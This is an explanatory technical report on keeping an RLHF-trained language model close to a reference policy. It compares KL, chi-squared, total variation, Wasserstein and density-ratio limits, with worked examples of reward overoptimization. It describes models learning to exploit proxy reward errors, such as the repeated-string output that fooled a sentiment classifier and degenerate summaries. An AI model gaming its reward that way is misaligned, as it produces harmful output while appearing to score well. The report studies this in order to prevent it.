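# How to Measure Closeness to a Trusted Reference Policy: KL, Chi-Squared, Total Variation, Wasserstein and Support Constraints

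## A reference policy, an imperfect reward and a limit on change

A policy assigns probabilities to possible outputs. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every response it could produce. To turn a language model into an assistant, developers usually start with a version whose behavior they know and broadly trust, called the reference policy, and train it further to score well on a reward. The reward only approximates what people want, so developers also penalize the model for moving away from the reference policy.

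As of 2026, most implementations use a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the penalty, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This is roughly the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained policy gives its own outputs and the probability the reference gives them. Other ways to keep a policy close to the reference are to limit how much probability moves, to limit how different the new outputs are from the old ones, or to ban outputs that the reference would almost never produce. Each of these permits changes that another forbids, so each protects against different mistakes in the reward.

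### Fitting a proxy reward and optimizing it

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, divide into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate responses written by people. The result usually serves as the reference policy. Next they sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask annotators which of the two is better, and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The fit normally rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

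P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A reward gap of 0 means a coin flip, and a gap of 1 means that annotators prefer A about 73% of the time. Only gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. With the KL penalty included, the aim is to maximize

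average reward − β × KL(trained || reference)

where β, the penalty strength, sets the weight of the distance against the reward.

The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the true reward is what people actually want. The reward error for a given output is the proxy reward minus the true reward. The problem, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) describe it in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that developers estimate the proxy from a limited set of comparisons and then optimize it "as if it were the objective".

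### Why the proxy is worst where the reference seldom goes

Annotators mostly compare responses produced by the reference or something like it. The reward model is therefore trained on many common responses and few or no rare ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may reward length itself, even where more text no longer helps.

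More data of the same kind does not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers the case of unlimited comparisons, where fitting finds the reward model with the lowest loss on the reference's responses. Unless the network can represent human preferences exactly, this model generally differs from the one with the lowest loss on the trained policy's responses. The two models are the same at the start of training but typically differ from then on.

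Optimization makes matters worse because it favors responses with high scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. Liu and colleagues point out that a proxy can be accurate on average over the comparisons and still fail badly at the response that maximizes it. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will be accurate on the responses that optimization selects.

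Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, show what this looks like with no penalty at all. They trained a model to continue passages of fiction, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. It learned to answer quite different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. A bonus for randomness did not help, and the output was still gibberish. So what had kept the text sensible was closeness to the original model, and variety alone was no substitute. Their stated reason for the KL penalty was to keep the policy from moving "too far from the range where r is valid", r being the reward model. (They wanted other things from it too, including varied output and, in the fiction task, text that stayed coherent and on topic.)

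### Overoptimization

A proxy reward that is wrong in places can still be useful early in training, when the proxy and true rewards tend to rise together. Overoptimization is the later stage, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained summarization policies against one reward model at a range of penalty strengths and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One heavily optimized summary of a post about taking up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and summaries of unrelated posts repeat much of the same misspelled complaint.

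Human judgments cost too much for large experiments, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled the comparisons used to train other reward models, and its score then served as the true reward. Many later experiments use the same setup. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that the pattern seen with learned reward models also occurs with rewards based on written grading criteria. On a medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at about step 240 and then declined while the proxy score kept rising.

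In overoptimization, the true reward falls as the proxy keeps rising. Suppose the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy would then partly select for favorable noise, so the true reward would rise by less than the proxy, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that something else must cause the fall, and they attribute it mainly to responses outside the range on which the reward model was trained. This is a reason to limit how far the policy moves from the reference. But, as Wang and colleagues argue, staying near the reference also suppresses valuable improvement and leaves the faulty objective unchanged. Improving the proxy is the other main remedy, though it usually takes more data, more models or more rounds of training.

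### A penalty and a hard limit

A distance from the reference policy can serve as a penalty or a hard limit. A penalty reduces the reward by β times the distance, while a hard limit rules out any policy beyond a set distance.

For KL and a fixed reward, a penalty and a limit lead to the same policies. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) minimizes KL divergence subject to a required average reward. The solution has the same form as in the penalized problem, where each output's reference probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar match for a limit on the mix of perspectives in a model's responses. For every limit tight enough to affect the optimum, some penalty weight gives the same optimum, which lies exactly on the limit.

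In practice, a fixed penalty and a hard limit behave differently because nobody knows the matching β in advance. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, a policy under a fixed penalty will move farther from the reference, while a policy under a hard limit must stay inside it. Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they therefore made the penalty act more like a limit by setting a target KL and adjusting β during training. They raised β by up to 2% per update when the policy was too far from the reference and lowered it when the policy was too close.

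A limit on distance from the reference policy is different from PPO's limit on how far the policy moves in a single update, because many small updates can still take the policy far from where it began. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) treats the two limits as separate KL penalties, one toward the reference and one toward the policy from the previous step.

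### Density ratios, tails and the word "distance"

Most of the distances in use are built from one quantity, the density ratio: the trained policy's probability of an output divided by the reference policy's. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 100 means that the output has become a hundred times as likely. The ratio also converts averages under one policy into averages under the other. For any quantity f,

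average of f under the trained policy = average of (density ratio × f) under the reference

Ackermann and colleagues use this identity to refit a reward model to the trained policy's responses without collecting new labels. If f is the reward error, the identity also shows that an output that contributes little to the average error under the reference can dominate the average under the trained policy when its ratio is large. Standard language models give every response a probability above zero, however small, so the ratio is always finite.

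How bad this can get depends on how large the rare errors are. A quantity is light-tailed if extreme values become rare exponentially fast or faster, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. The normal distribution is light-tailed. A value more than 5 standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 3.5 million draws, and one more than 10 above it about once in 10^23. A quantity that exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x above 1) is heavy-tailed. It exceeds 5 once in 25 draws, 10 once in 100, and 100 once in 10,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formally defines a quantity X as heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without bound as x grows, for every t > 0. The rewards of a finite set of responses can't strictly meet this definition, because they have a maximum. The paper counts a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution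 describes it well over the range it covers and that range reaches large enough values.

Most of the measures that follow are "distances" only in a loose sense. A mathematical metric gives the same number in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. KL divergence has neither property. KL(trained || reference) and KL(reference || trained) are different quantities, and the second is called forward KL. Lambert calls "KL distance" a colloquial term, and using it is harmless as long as the direction is clear.

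A deeper division is whether a measure takes into account how similar two outputs are. KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which also includes forward KL and total variation (*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, 2026). All of these compare only probabilities. Suppose one policy shifts some probability from "Paris" to "It is Paris", another shifts the same amount from "Paris" to an insult, and the reference gave both replacements equal probability. Every f-divergence puts the two policies equally far from the reference. A Wasserstein distance can tell them apart because it also uses a chosen ground metric, which measures how different single outputs are. However, not every method that uses a Wasserstein distance compares outputs this way. Wang and colleagues use one between possible rewards, without considering how similar two responses are.

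### The running example

Suppose the responses to some prompt fall into three groups. Ordinary answers have zero value. Good answers have positive value, and the proxy scores them correctly. Exploits are harmful responses that the proxy wrongly scores highly. The reference policy produces an exploit about once in 10,000 responses.

| | Ordinary answers | Good answers | Exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
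|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 10 | | |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −10 | | |
| Reference policy | 0.9 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 0.1009 | 0.0989 |
| Policy G | 0.8001 | 0.1998 | 0.0001 | 0.2008 | 0.1988 |
| Policy E | 0.8911 | 0.0989 | 0.0100 | 0.1989 | −0.0011 |

On the reference's own responses, this proxy looks excellent. Its average is off by only 0.002, and just one in 5,000 randomly drawn pairs of responses contains an exploit. A data set as large as the one Stiennon and colleagues released, which has 64,832 comparisons, would include about 13 such pairs if drawn from this reference. But the proxy's error on exploits is large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it implies that people will choose an exploit over a good answer 9,999 times in 10,000, whereas the true reward implies that they would do so about once in 60,000.

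Without a limit on change, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward produces only exploits, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −10. The policy that maximizes the true reward produces only good answers and has a true reward of 1, about ten times that of the reference. Both policies are far from the reference, so a limit tight enough to rule out the first may well rule out the second.

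The two policies in the lower rows make smaller changes to the reference policy. Policy G doubles the probability of good answers and takes the added probability from ordinary ones. Policy E raises the probability of exploits to 1% and scales everything else down by about 1%. Their proxy rewards rise by nearly the same amount, 0.0999 for G and 0.0980 for E, so the reward model is almost no help in choosing between them. But the true reward rises by 0.0999 under G and falls by 0.1000 under E.

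G has a density ratio of 0.89 on ordinary answers, 2 on good answers and 1 on exploits. E has a ratio of 0.99 on ordinary and good answers, and 100 on exploits. Under which distances is E farther from the reference than G?

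## Each distance guards against one class of reward errors

Policies G and E differ in their average reward error. The error is 20 on exploits and 0 on everything else, so it averages 0.002 under the reference and under G, and 0.2 under E. The average true reward is the average proxy reward minus the average error, so a limit on distance protects the true reward only if it keeps the average error low. Nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, so the cautious approach is to find the largest average error possible under any policy within the limit. Researchers in another field have solved this problem for most of the distances in use, though for a different purpose.

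### The worst case within a limit

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the relevant probabilities are uncertain. The decision-maker defines an ambiguity set of all the distributions considered possible, then picks the decision with the best worst-case outcome across the set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Many later ambiguity sets are balls, which contain all the distributions within some radius of a known one, usually derived from data.

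The usual purpose is to avoid being misled by a limited sample. The decision that looks best on past data often does worse than expected later, because optimization favors decisions that happened to do well on that sample. If the ball is large enough to contain the real distribution, the real loss can't exceed the worst-case loss over the ball.

In RLHF, the reference policy takes the place of the data and the reward error takes the place of the cost:

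worst overestimate = the largest average reward error under any policy within distance r of the reference

This search for the worst distribution is the inner half of a DRO problem. If training raises the proxy reward by more than the worst overestimate minus the reference's average error, the true reward must have risen too. In the running example, the proxy is wrong only on exploits, so the worst overestimate is 20 times the highest exploit probability that the limit allows.

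DRO researchers speak of "nature" choosing the worst distribution, but this is a figure of speech, since quantities such as newspaper demand aren't adversarial. In RLHF, a training algorithm does choose the distribution, and it searches for high scores, including mistaken ones. A larger radius makes a DRO decision more cautious, because the decision has to hold up against more distributions, but it gives less protection in RLHF, because the optimizer can move further from the reference policy.

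For this reason, DRO's arguments about which distance is best don't carry over directly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, object that a KL ball around a finite sample typically has no chance of containing the real distribution. A KL ball excludes any distribution that gives probability to outcomes absent from the sample, and a continuous distribution always does. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, likewise object that KL and chi-squared balls leave out too many relevant distributions. But RLHF has no unknown distribution to capture, because the reference is a model whose probabilities developers can compute. Developers also often want to exclude policies that produce things the reference never would.

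### Which errors each distance controls

The table gives the worst overestimate for each distance. All averages are under the reference policy, where the error has mean m and standard deviation s. A distance "controls" a class of errors if the worst overestimate is finite for every error in that class.

| Limit | Errors it controls | Worst overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most r | Bounded errors | r × the maximum error + (1 − r) × the average of the highest 1 − r share of errors |
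| KL at most r | Errors with a finite exponential moment | The smallest value, over all λ > 0, of λr + λ log(average of e^(error/λ)) |
| Chi-squared at most r | Errors with finite variance | At most m + s√r |
| Density ratio at most c | Errors with finite mean size | The average of the highest 1/c share of errors |
| Wasserstein-1 at most r | Errors that change slowly with the ground metric | At most m + r × the steepest rate of change |

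An error has a finite exponential moment if the average of e^(t × error) is finite for some t > 0, which is true of light-tailed errors. For normally distributed errors with mean m and standard deviation s, the KL formula simplifies to m + s√(2r), where r is the permitted KL divergence. Kuhn and colleagues credit this result to Hu and Hong (2013). Quadrupling the permitted KL divergence therefore doubles the largest possible rise in the average error.

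The chi-squared formula connects DRO with the older statistical idea of penalizing a decision for the variance of its loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that for bounded losses the worst case over a chi-squared ball closely approximates the average plus a standard-deviation term. They use the halved version of the divergence, which turns √r into √(2r). *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) restates their condition for exact equality, that the variance be large enough relative to the radius and the range of the values. Otherwise, the formula would require the worst distribution to give some outcomes a negative probability.

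The Wasserstein formula holds because moving probability p over a distance d changes the average error by at most p × d × the error's steepest rate of change, and the limit caps the total of p × d. Kuhn and colleagues show that this bound is exact if the error is a convex function on all of Euclidean space. In the worst case, a tiny share of the probability then moves extremely far. When responses have limited length, probability has less room to move, so the formula may overstate the danger.

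The other four rows have a common explanation. Each of these limits restricts the average, under the reference, of some charge φ(w) on the density ratio w. For KL the charge is w log w − w + 1, for chi-squared it is (w − 1)², and for total variation it is half the absolute value of w − 1. A ratio cap fits the pattern if the charge is zero up to c and infinite beyond it. Every such charge has a *convex conjugate*, defined as

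φ*(t) = the largest value of wt − φ(w) over all w ≥ 0

It follows at once that wt is never more than φ(w) + φ*(t). Setting t to error/λ, multiplying by λ and averaging under the reference gives

average error under the trained policy ≤ λ × distance + λ × average of φ*(error/λ) under the reference

This holds for every λ > 0. The first term on the right is finite for any permitted policy, so the right-hand side is finite whenever the second term is. For KL, φ*(t) is e^t − 1, and its average is finite only if the probability of large errors falls at least exponentially with their size. For chi-squared, φ*(t) is t²/4 + t (for t of at least −2), which requires only a finite variance. For a ratio cap, it is ct when t is positive, so a finite mean is enough. For total variation, it is infinite once t exceeds ½, so the error must have a maximum. At t = 20, φ*(t) is about 485 million for KL, 120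 for chi-squared and 100 for a ratio cap of 5.

The more steeply a distance penalizes large density ratios, the wider the class of reward errors it guards against. Bounded errors all have finite exponential moments, errors with finite exponential moments have finite variance (at least on the overestimate side, which is what matters here), and errors with finite variance have a finite mean. In that sense, a ratio cap controls the widest class and total variation the narrowest. The Wasserstein class doesn't fit into this order, because a bounded error can still jump between two similar responses, and an error that changes gradually can be unbounded.

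A constraint that guards against more reward errors does so by forbidding more policies, including some harmless ones. Suppose a harmless phrase appears once in a billion responses and training makes it ten times as common. This violates a ratio cap of 5 but barely changes the KL divergence.

For very small changes, the choice of distance matters much less. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for bounded errors, all smooth f-divergences give the same worst overestimate near the reference once they are put on a common scale. Total variation is an exception because its penalty has a kink at a density ratio of 1. For the smooth divergences, the overestimate is the average error plus a standard-deviation term, as for chi-squared, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than that term. This approximation requires every density ratio to stay close to 1. In the running example, the standard deviation of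 the error is 0.2, so an exploit's error is about 100 standard deviations above the average. The worst policy puts its extra probability on exploits, and the approximation is already poor by the time they have doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

### The penalty as an adversary

So far we have fixed the reward error and taken the worst case over policies, but the same mathematics also works if we fix the policy and take the worst case over errors. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that maximizing a reward minus a convex penalty is equivalent to a game against an adversary. The adversary may change the reward but incurs a penalty for doing so, determined by the convex conjugate of the original penalty.

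Let Δ be the amount that the adversary subtracts from an output's reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, the price is

β × (average of e^(Δ/β) under the reference − 1)

which is the conjugate term from the earlier inequality, with Δ in place of the error and β in place of λ. Large cuts are exponentially expensive, except on outputs that the reference hardly ever produces. Negative values of Δ, which raise the reward, bring the price down.

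Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the price into a budget. The adversary's best move always has a price of exactly zero, so it makes no difference to restrict the adversary to changes for which

average of e^(Δ/β) under the reference ≤ 1

(In their notation β is the inverse of the penalty strength.) To see why this is the right set, take any policy and any Δ within the budget. Then

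average of Δ under the policy − β × KL
= average under the policy of β log(e^(Δ/β) × reference probability / policy probability)
≤ β log(average under the policy of e^(Δ/β) × reference probability / policy probability)
= β log(average of e^(Δ/β) under the reference)
≤ 0

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the last step uses the budget. An adversary within the budget therefore can't reduce the policy's expected reward by more than β × KL. It can reach that amount exactly by setting Δ to β log(density ratio) for each output, so the KL penalty equals the worst loss that any change within the budget could cause.

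If Δ is the actual reward error, subtracting it from the proxy reward gives the true reward. So whenever the error fits within the budget, the average true reward is at least the average proxy reward minus the KL penalty.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the set with two actions that have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. The reference policy chooses each action half the time, and the penalty strength is 1.

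| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trained policy | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| Worst change in the reward (−Δ) | −0.139 | +0.161 |
| Reward after the change | 0.961 | 0.961 |

The trained policy has an average proxy reward of 0.972 and a KL divergence of 0.011, which leaves 0.961 after the penalty. Both actions also have a reward of 0.961 after the adversary changes the rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition, since the policy can no longer gain by favoring either action. A weaker penalty lets the policy favor one action more strongly and limits how much the adversary can lower that action's reward. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the policy chooses A 95% of the time, and the worst change lowers A's reward by only 0.064.

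Husain and colleagues also prove that the penalized policy is optimal for the adversary's reward, a result they call "particularly striking". It means little in a case like this one, because the adversary's reward is the same for both actions, which makes every policy optimal for it, including the reference. The lower bound on the true reward is the useful result.

Brekelmans and colleagues also computed the adversary's changes for agents in a small grid world, where picking up a pill earns 5 points and stepping in water loses 1. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water. Agents trained with a stronger penalty could withstand larger reward cuts, but their penalized reward was lower. These experiments illustrate what the formula implies, but they are not evidence about the mistakes that learned reward models make.

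### When the guarantee fails or is too weak to help

Since e^0 is 1, leaving every reward unchanged already uses up the budget, so the adversary can't lower one reward without raising another. A proxy that overrates some outputs and gets all the others right is therefore outside the budget, however small the error. The proxy in the running example has this kind of error.

Suppose that in the two-action case the true reward of A is only 0.5, while B's is 0.8, the same as its proxy reward. The error is 0.6 on A and 0 on B, and the average of e^(error) under the reference is 1.41. Training lowers the true reward from 0.65 under the reference to 0.628, well below the 0.961 that the guarantee would have given.

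We can repair the guarantee by subtracting a constant, because shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best. The constant is β log(average of e^(error/β) under the reference), which here is 0.344. The repaired guarantee is that the true reward will be at least 0.617. This is correct but doesn't help, because developers could have had 0.65 by leaving the model unchanged.

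The classes in the table raise a similar difficulty. Rewards over a finite set of responses have a maximum, so strictly speaking the errors belong to every class except perhaps the Wasserstein one, which depends on the ground metric. The worst overestimate is therefore finite for all the f-divergences and for a ratio cap, and the classes indicate whether it is likely to be small enough to be useful. If the errors look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach, the KL formula will give a finite but enormous number.

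Every formula also requires an estimate of the errors, and a modest sample is likely to miss exploits because they are so rare. A random sample of 1,000 responses from the reference has about a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, estimates of the average, standard deviation, exponential moment and maximum of the errors would all give a worst overestimate of zero, for any distance and any limit.

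In other cases the bound is too pessimistic, because it describes the policy that maximizes the reward *error*, whereas training maximizes the *proxy*. If a limit permits both G and E, the worst overestimate is at least 0.2, but a training run that ended at G would have an average error of 0.002. For KL, the worst policy has the same form as the penalized policy, with e^(error/λ) in place of e^(proxy/β). If λ = β, the two policies are the same only when all outputs have the same true reward, so that every difference in proxy score is an error. The more the proxy reflects real differences in quality, the further the trained policy will usually be from the worst case. Considering only true rewards that correlate with the proxy on the reference's behavior can tighten the bound, because it rules out a proxy that is nothing but error.

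## What a KL penalty guarantees

The exact formula for the KL divergence, the average log density ratio under the trained policy, is

KL(trained || reference) = sum over outputs of trained probability × log(trained probability / reference probability)

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. This report uses natural logarithms throughout, so KL is measured in nats. A policy that always gives a response the reference produces one time in 10,000 has a KL of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

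For the two policies in the running example, with the terms in the order ordinary answers, good answers, exploits:

G: 0.8001 × log 0.889 + 0.1998 × log 2 + 0.0001 × log 1 = −0.094 + 0.138 + 0 = 0.044 nats
E: 0.8911 × log 0.990 + 0.0989 × log 0.990 + 0.0100 × log 100 = −0.009 − 0.001 + 0.046 = 0.036 nats

So E, which makes exploits a hundred times as common, is slightly closer to the reference in KL than G, which doubles the good answers. A density ratio of 100 contributes only log 100 = 4.6 per unit of probability, and E puts 1% of its probability on exploits. Any KL limit that permits G therefore permits E. With a KL penalty, E also has a higher penalized reward than G for every β above about 0.23, because their proxy rewards are nearly equal.

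### The optimal policy

The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a simple formula:

tilted probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z, where Z = average of e^(reward/β) under the reference

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the reward, which gives reward = β log(tilted/reference) + β log Z. Substituting this into the training objective gives, for any trained policy,

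average reward − β × KL(trained || reference) = β log Z − β × KL(trained || tilted)

Only the last term depends on the trained policy. A KL divergence is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 makes the average of log(tilted/trained) at most the average of tilted/trained minus one, which is at most zero. The right-hand side is therefore largest when the trained policy equals the tilted policy.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, e^(reward/β) is the strength of the evidence for each output, and the tilted policy is the posterior. Training then amounts to approximating that posterior as closely as possible. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect. In their view,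 the penalty turns training into a problem of updating a distribution, which is why the model keeps its fluency and variety.

The Bayesian reading does not protect against false evidence, though. At β = 1, the proxy in the running example counts as evidence favoring an exploit over an ordinary answer by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. This turns prior odds of 1 to 9,000 into posterior odds of 2.4 to 1. The table shows the optimal policy at several penalty strengths.

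| β | Share of exploits | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 0 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.0006 | 0.112 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.005 | 0.136 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0.068 | 0.290 | 0.015 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.40 | 0.836 | −0.504 |
| 1 | 65% | 5.4 | 6.61 | −6.45 |

True reward peaks at about 0.113, near β = 4. Below about β = 2.7, training leaves the model worse than the reference. The collapse is abrupt because training multiplies the probability of an output with reward R by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), which grows rapidly as β falls. An output with reference probability q dominates roughly once R/β exceeds log(1/q), which for exploits happens at a β of about 1.1. Halving β from 4 to 2 loses most of the true reward, and halving it again gives a model that mostly produces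 exploits.

### Why KL is convenient

KL is popular partly because of this closed form, which can also be solved for the reward. If the trained policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal β log(trained/reference) plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train the policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO as one of a family of methods that share this derivation.

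KL also suits models that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Training code can therefore charge each token

β × (log trained probability of the token − log reference probability of the token)

and the charges add up to the penalty for the whole response. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes, the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the response, whereas the penalty is spread over the tokens.

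Finally, KL is an average over the trained policy's outputs, which training generates anyway. Lambert describes estimating it by sampling many responses from the trained policy, computing each response's log-probability under both policies, and averaging the trained policy's log-probability minus the reference's. Training code often uses other estimators.

These reasons explain why KL is easy to use, but they have nothing to do with reward errors and don't show whether KL guards against the right mistakes.

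### The square-root bound

The identity that gave the optimal policy also limits how much *any* policy can change an average. Replace the reward by an arbitrary score f, set β to 1, and drop the last term, which is never positive. This leaves the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which is also behind the earlier worst-case formula for KL:

average of f under the trained policy ≤ KL(trained || reference) + log(average of e^f under the reference)

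Equality holds for the policy tilted by f, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

The earlier square-root formula for normally distributed errors extends, as a bound, to any sub-Gaussian score, meaning one whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Formally, a score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every t, the average of e^(t × (score − mean)) under the reference is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Any score confined to a range of width w qualifies, with σ = w/2. Setting f to t × (score − mean) and dividing by t gives

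rise in the average score ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 KL)/σ, so

rise in the average score ≤ σ√(2 KL)

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives this result for rewards and stresses that a better training algorithm cannot get around it. If the tails are somewhat heavier than normal (sub-gamma), the bound gains a term proportional to KL, and if they are much heavier, the bound no longer holds.

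The score can be the proxy reward, the true reward or the reward error, each with its own σ. Applying the inequality to the negative of the true reward gives a safety guarantee. Whatever the proxy, a policy's expected true reward can be at most σ√(2 KL) below the reference policy's.

How useful this bound is depends on σ, which rare large errors can make far larger than the standard deviation. The reward error in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.2, but the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is about 4.7. At E's KL of 0.036, the bound allows the average error to rise by up to 1.25. The largest possible rise at that KL is 0.198, and E attains it because it raises the probability of exploits and scales down the probability of everything else by the same factor, just as tilting by the error would.

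For the optimal policy there is an exact formula. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that

gain in average reward = β × (KL(trained || reference) + KL(reference || trained))

This formula follows from averaging reward/β = log(trained/reference) + log Z under each policy and subtracting. The paper presents the result as disproving the square-root law, but the two conflict less than that suggests. If the reward is normally distributed under the reference, the two KL divergences are equal and the formula reduces to exactly σ√(2 KL). For other rewards, the square root is a ceiling, and the formula gives how far below it the optimum lies.

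Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the gain in *any* reward, including the true one, equals its covariance with the density ratio under the reference. When β is large, the ratio is close to 1 + (proxy − average proxy)/β, so the gain in true reward is about

covariance of true and proxy rewards under the reference / β

A strong enough KL penalty therefore guarantees some improvement whenever the two rewards are positively correlated on the reference's outputs, at least if both rewards are bounded. In the running example, the covariance is 0.080, which predicts a gain of 0.0080 at β = 10. The actual gain is 0.0077. This is small, and we can't tell from the formula how far β can fall before the gain becomes a loss.

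These gains can be computed from averages under the reference policy, so developers can forecast them before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough. But the estimates converge slowly when β is small. In the running example with β = 1, developers whose sample missed the exploits would predict an average proxy reward of 0.23, but the true average is 6.61.

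### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling also optimizes a proxy, but without any training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This defines a new policy, and researchers often measure how hard it optimizes by its KL divergence from the reference.

To find the KL, let u be the share of the reference's responses that score below a given response. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, a response wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so its density ratio is n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u under best-of-n, where log u averages −1/n. The result is

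KL(best-of-n || reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers treated it as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is only an upper bound. If the reference has only two equally likely outputs, the real KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when n is small enough that the same response is unlikely to turn up twice.

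The running example has only three possible scores, so the formula overstates the KL there too. For n = 2, it gives 0.19 nats, but the actual KL is 0.037. That is almost the same as E's KL, yet the true reward rises to 0.188.

The contrast is sharper at larger n. Best-of-43 has a KL of 2.2 nats, produces exploits 0.4% of the time and has a true reward of 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. The tilted policy with the same KL and the same faulty proxy produces exploits 30% of the time and has a true reward of −2.9. Best-of-n does better because it depends only on the order of the scores, so scoring exploits at 10 rather than 2 has no effect, and because it can't multiply any output's probability by more than n. It also fails with enough draws, and best-of-10,000 returns an exploit 63% of the time. A policy's KL alone therefore doesn't show whether it is safe.

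### The 2022 overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues' experiments made KL the standard horizontal axis for plots of overoptimization. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, their proxies had 3 million to 3 billion, and their data set had 100,000 comparisons. They optimized a language model against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO.

With d = √KL, and rewards measured from the reference's level, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves to the gold score:

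best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. The best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and held up when later tested at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This successful prediction is better evidence for the curve than a good fit alone. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

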